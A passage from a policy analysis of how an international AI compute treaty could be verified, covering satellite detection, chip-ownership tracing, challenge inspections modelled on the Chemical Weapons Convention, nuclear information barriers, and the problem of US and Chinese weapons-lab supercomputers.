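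The power figures in these rows are not fully comparable. The MT-3000's figure, for example, leaves out cooling and the network, so a real Tianhe would draw more.

Satellites would be most useful for enforcing the looser treaty caps. A 10-megawatt site full of H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a cap at that level could be enforced fairly well if inspectors could find every larger site. The same site could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, long before anyone found it.

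Small military clusters are the main gap in detection. Ten of NUDT's cabinets would draw less than 1 megawatt, which is normal for a large hospital, and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over eight months. At the lowest estimate of 15,500 chips, Tianhe Xingyi would draw less than 5 megawatts. If Guangzhou had not announced the machine, satellite analysts might not have found it.

### Tracing chips to their owners

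Investigators can also use chip sales to work out who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, around a quarter of the world total.

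For a search for Chinese military computers, the count has three gaps:

- It puts all buyers in mainland China into one category, so it cannot separate an army institute from an internet company.
- It covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. If NUDT made another 160,000 MT-3000s, the total would not change.
- It records who owns the chips, not where they are or what they do, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains.

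The American side has a similar gap. Government laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, are in the "Other" category with small cloud companies and private firms.

Smuggling makes the ownership figures even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, and the 1.12 million figure above excludes smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that perhaps a million chips worldwide have no known owner, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But records may list someone else as a smuggled chip's owner, such as the foreign dealer who first bought it, so the true limit could be higher.

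Customs records sometimes expose the trade in servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data among five methods that a government can use without the suspect's permission, along with satellites and similar sensors, energy monitoring, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Any of these methods can miss a site, but another may still detect it.

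None of this is needed to find the known Chinese centres, which advertise their computers. Satellites could help to show whether the armed forces also have unannounced, closed clusters, but they reveal hardly anything about what a machine runs. Wasil and colleagues mention a group that used commercial images to find new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, though people still had to argue about the purpose of the work.

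### Challenge inspections and managed access

Inspectors eventually have to go inside military computing sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the best-developed rules for entering a military site at short notice. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar inspections for data centres.

Under the convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, including an army base, and the host has no right to refuse. The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It can then dispute the boundaries of the area to be inspected, but it must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival. In the meantime, they can watch the exits. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

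The host can protect its secrets through **managed access**. It may remove papers, cover equipment and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it bars them from a room, it must make every reasonable effort to settle their concern another way.

These rules look well suited to military secrets, but states have barely tested them. During the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, and states only practised the procedure in exercises. A government that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish, and it may face a similar request in return. An agreement on computing would probably have the same problem, especially if the evidence for an accusation came from satellite images of chillers.

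### A nuclear measurement that hides its own data

Covers and locked doors can't protect a secret that the measurement itself reveals. Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that ran from 1996 to 2002. The two countries wanted to show that containers held plutonium from dismantled weapons. A radiation detector could confirm this, but the detailed readings might also reveal the weapons' design.

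The project's solution was an **information barrier**, a sealed system in which a computer analyses the readings and shows the inspector only a red or green light. The system checked a few agreed points, such as whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a certain amount. To test whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, the system checked that there was less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, without showing the inspector the actual ratio.

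The host needs to know that the box doesn't store or transmit the readings, and the inspector needs to know that its green light is accurate. They can design the box together, test it on unclassified plutonium, and build several copies. The inspector then picks one copy for the measurement and another to take apart. The Trilateral Initiative demonstrated prototypes, but the countries never put the system into regular use.

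### An inspection of a computer hall

Suppose the United States suspects that a PLA institute has trained a model above a treaty's cap, and asks to inspect its computer hall. With the chemical and nuclear methods combined, the inspection might go like this:

1. **The request.** The United States gives the location and the suspected violation. It would need some evidence, such as unexplained chip purchases or a witness.
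2. **The exits.** Inspectors watch the gates while the two sides settle the boundaries. This should stop anyone from removing cabinets of hardware. It would do less to keep a model on the site, because the parameters of even a very large one fit on a single storage drive.
3. **Preparation.** The institute removes papers and covers screens. The chemical convention also lets a host log off its computers, but here that rule would have to be reversed, because the inspectors would want the machine and its records left as they were.
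4. **Counting.** Inspectors count the cabinets and open some at random. In a hall with 625 cabinets, opening 59 would give at least a 95% chance of finding undeclared hardware if it was in 5% of them.
5. **Capacity.** From the number and type of chips, inspectors calculate the largest training run that the hall could have completed since it opened. If this is below the cap, they can leave without asking about any job.
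6. **The jobs.** If the hall could have broken the cap, a jointly built sealed computer reads the job records. It answers only whether any run, or series of connected runs, went over the limit.
7. **The report.** The inspectors report what they found and where the institute kept them out.

The first five steps use existing techniques and would reveal fairly little about weapons work. The chip count might still be sensitive, because a rival could use it to work out how detailed the institute's simulations could be.

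The sixth step is much less certain. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors should get enough access to rule out a banned training run without seeing exactly what the machine does, but that an inspection could probably detect such a run only if the chips kept activity logs. Without these logs, the sealed computer would be relying on records that the institute itself had written, so its answer could be wrong even if it worked correctly.

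### Software leaves no sample

Chemical inspectors can collect evidence that the host country cannot easily remove. In 1992, investigators took soil from a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had bombed almost four years earlier, and a British laboratory found compounds that sarin leaves when it breaks down. Plutonium is even harder to disguise up close, because nothing can stop it from emitting radiation.

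A processor that has trained a language model is physically the same as one that has forecast the weather. Training leaves behind only data, which the owner can copy or delete. Inspectors may find the model, the training text or the logs, but failing to find them is weak evidence of innocence, weaker than a clean soil sample.

Speed also matters more for computing. A delay of 108 hours is tolerable when the evidence lasts for years, but on the largest estimate, Tianhe Xingyi could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about four days. A run that started after the inspectors landed could therefore finish before they entered the site. The MIRI draft's 24-hour limit is more realistic.

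Checking for AI training with a sealed box would also be harder than checking plutonium. The ratio of two plutonium isotopes is a number, and the countries agreed on a limit for it. Whether a job counts as AI training can be a matter of judgement, for example when a weapons simulation trains a small neural network as it runs. Negotiators would have to write a definition precise enough for a computer to apply to secret code.

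Inspectors could settle some cases by looking at the hardware. A hall full of Nvidia B300s would be hard to pass off as a site for traditional weapons simulation, because those chips have very little FP64 capacity. The same claim would be entirely believable if the hall held MT-3000s, since NUDT designed that chip for simulation. When the hardware doesn't settle the question, inspectors would depend on evidence from outside the machine, such as staff interviews, the monitoring devices that researchers have proposed, or the later appearance of a model that the institute could not have obtained elsewhere.

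### AI data centres on military sites

Because inspection is so much harder on a military base, a treaty could ask governments not to put AI data centres there. Scher and Thiergart write that physical access can often take the place of technical methods until those are ready, but access is what a host is least willing to give on a military site.

Keeping commercial AI clusters off military bases would also protect the army. If a cluster shares a base with a missile unit, every request to see the cluster is also a request to enter the base. The host might refuse for reasons unrelated to AI, and the other side could not tell whether the refusal was about AI.

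In 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to build AI data centres on five of its bases. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for the same purpose, including Savannah River, which processes tritium for nuclear warheads. The policy makes commercial sense because these sites have spare land and, in some cases, good power connections, but it would weaken any American complaint about Chinese AI clusters on PLA land.

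### El Capitan and AI at the American weapons laboratories

Chinese negotiators would probably first mention El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992. It relies on laboratory experiments and simulation to judge whether ageing warheads still work and whether replacement parts would affect them. El Capitan runs detailed three-dimensional simulations for this purpose, repeating them many times with slightly different inputs to show how uncertain the results are. Livermore shares it with the two other weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia.

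The same American weapons computer is well suited to AI. Its more than 44,000 AMD processors have a combined peak FP16 performance about four times LineShine's, yet it draws about 30 megawatts, compared with LineShine's 42. It is therefore a much larger problem for a cap than any known Tianhe or Sunway machine.

The laboratories already use large AI models. Under an agreement announced in January 2025, OpenAI supplied one of its reasoning models to run on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers at all three laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. The laboratories also train their own neural networks. A Livermore network trained on simulations of fusion experiments estimated the chance of ignition at above 70% before the successful attempt of December 2022.

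Venado would be awkward to inspect. It has 2,560 Nvidia chips, each combining a processor with an H100-class accelerator. At 40% of their peak, they could train a model further by 10²³ FLOP in a little over a day, which is the limit in the MIRI draft. A Chinese inspector would find a leading American model on a nuclear-weapons network, with enough hardware to improve it. The laboratory could truthfully say that it was only running the model, which the draft allows, but it could not prove this without showing its job records.

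The overlap between hardware for weapons simulation and hardware for AI is likely to grow. Los Alamos has ordered a new classified machine called Mission, which will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the same family that companies are buying for AI. An inspector who saw those chips at a weapons laboratory could no longer conclude from the hardware that the site was meant for simulation.

### What Washington would have to open

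The United States would give up very little in the first stage of a reciprocal agreement, because it already publishes most of the basic facts.

| Information | El Capitan | Tianhe Xingyi | Chinese nuclear weapons academy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Published | Published | Known |
| Number and type of chips | Published | Undisclosed | Largely unknown |
| Benchmark score and power | Published | Undisclosed | Unknown |
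| Stated purpose | Nuclear weapons | Science, industry and AI | Little public detail |
| List of jobs | Secret | Undisclosed | Unknown |

China would have to disclose new facts in nearly every row. It could reasonably ask for something in return, and the only valuable thing the United States has left to offer is in the last row.

The two governments would also disagree about which machines to compare. Tianhe Xingyi is military-built, but it stands in a civilian centre in Guangzhou with industrial customers. Its closest American equivalent is probably a research computer such as Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which scientists from many countries use. El Capitan's counterpart is whatever the China Academy of Engineering Physics has in its own buildings. If Washington asked to inspect the Guangzhou centre, Beijing could ask to visit Oak Ridge in return, and both sides could accept without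 opening a weapons laboratory. A request to see the academy's machines would bring El Capitan into the negotiations.

American law would make that difficult. The Atomic Energy Act puts information about nuclear weapon design in its own category of secrecy, and a foreign inspector could not see it without special authority. The 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, even though the convention gives hosts no such right. The US agreement with the IAEA excludes activities of direct national security significance, and the United States decides which those are. China could demand the same right of refusal and the same exclusion for computing, and the United States would find it hard to object. Neither country's military computers would then be open to inspection.

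American and Chinese weapons scientists have worked together on verification before. From 1994 to 1998, American weapons laboratories ran a technical exchange with Chinese nuclear institutes, including the China Academy of Engineering Physics, on subjects such as protecting and accounting for nuclear material. It ended amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. A similar spying scandal could easily end an inspection programme.

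### Keeping civilian training off weapons computers

Governments may never reveal what their weapons computers run, but each could list these machines and declare that it won't train general-purpose AI models on them. Civilian training would take place only at other sites, where inspectors could watch it. Inspectors would check the size of the weapons computers but not the jobs they run, so the secret work could continue.

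Such a declaration would be believable now because neither country has much reason to break it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's AI data centre in Tennessee. By the same measure, Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and El Capitan would be less than 4% of its size. If the American government wanted a better model, it would use a company's cluster and keep El Capitan for work on warheads. China also has faster options than a Tianhe.

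An effective treaty would change those incentives, because the unmonitored weapons computers would become the best remaining places for a banned run. Compliance with the declaration would then depend mainly on the fear of being caught. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and a weapons laboratory selects its staff partly for their ability to keep secrets.

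The declaration would still be useful, because a leaked document about a language model at a weapons laboratory would then be evidence of a violation. A ban on civilian training alone would leave an army free to train a model for itself. A better version would ban any general-purpose training run above the cap but allow the laboratories to run finished models and train small scientific networks.

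Inspectors could check the hardware listed in the declaration before a machine starts secret work. El Capitan spent its first months on unclassified science, including a tsunami-forecasting project, and moved to a classified network in 2025. During a period like that, inspectors could count the chips, examine the network and run their own speed tests without seeing anything about warheads. China could offer the same access to the next Tianhe before its first customers arrive. Both countries would have to allow another visit after any major upgrade, such as the one in Guangzhou in 2025.
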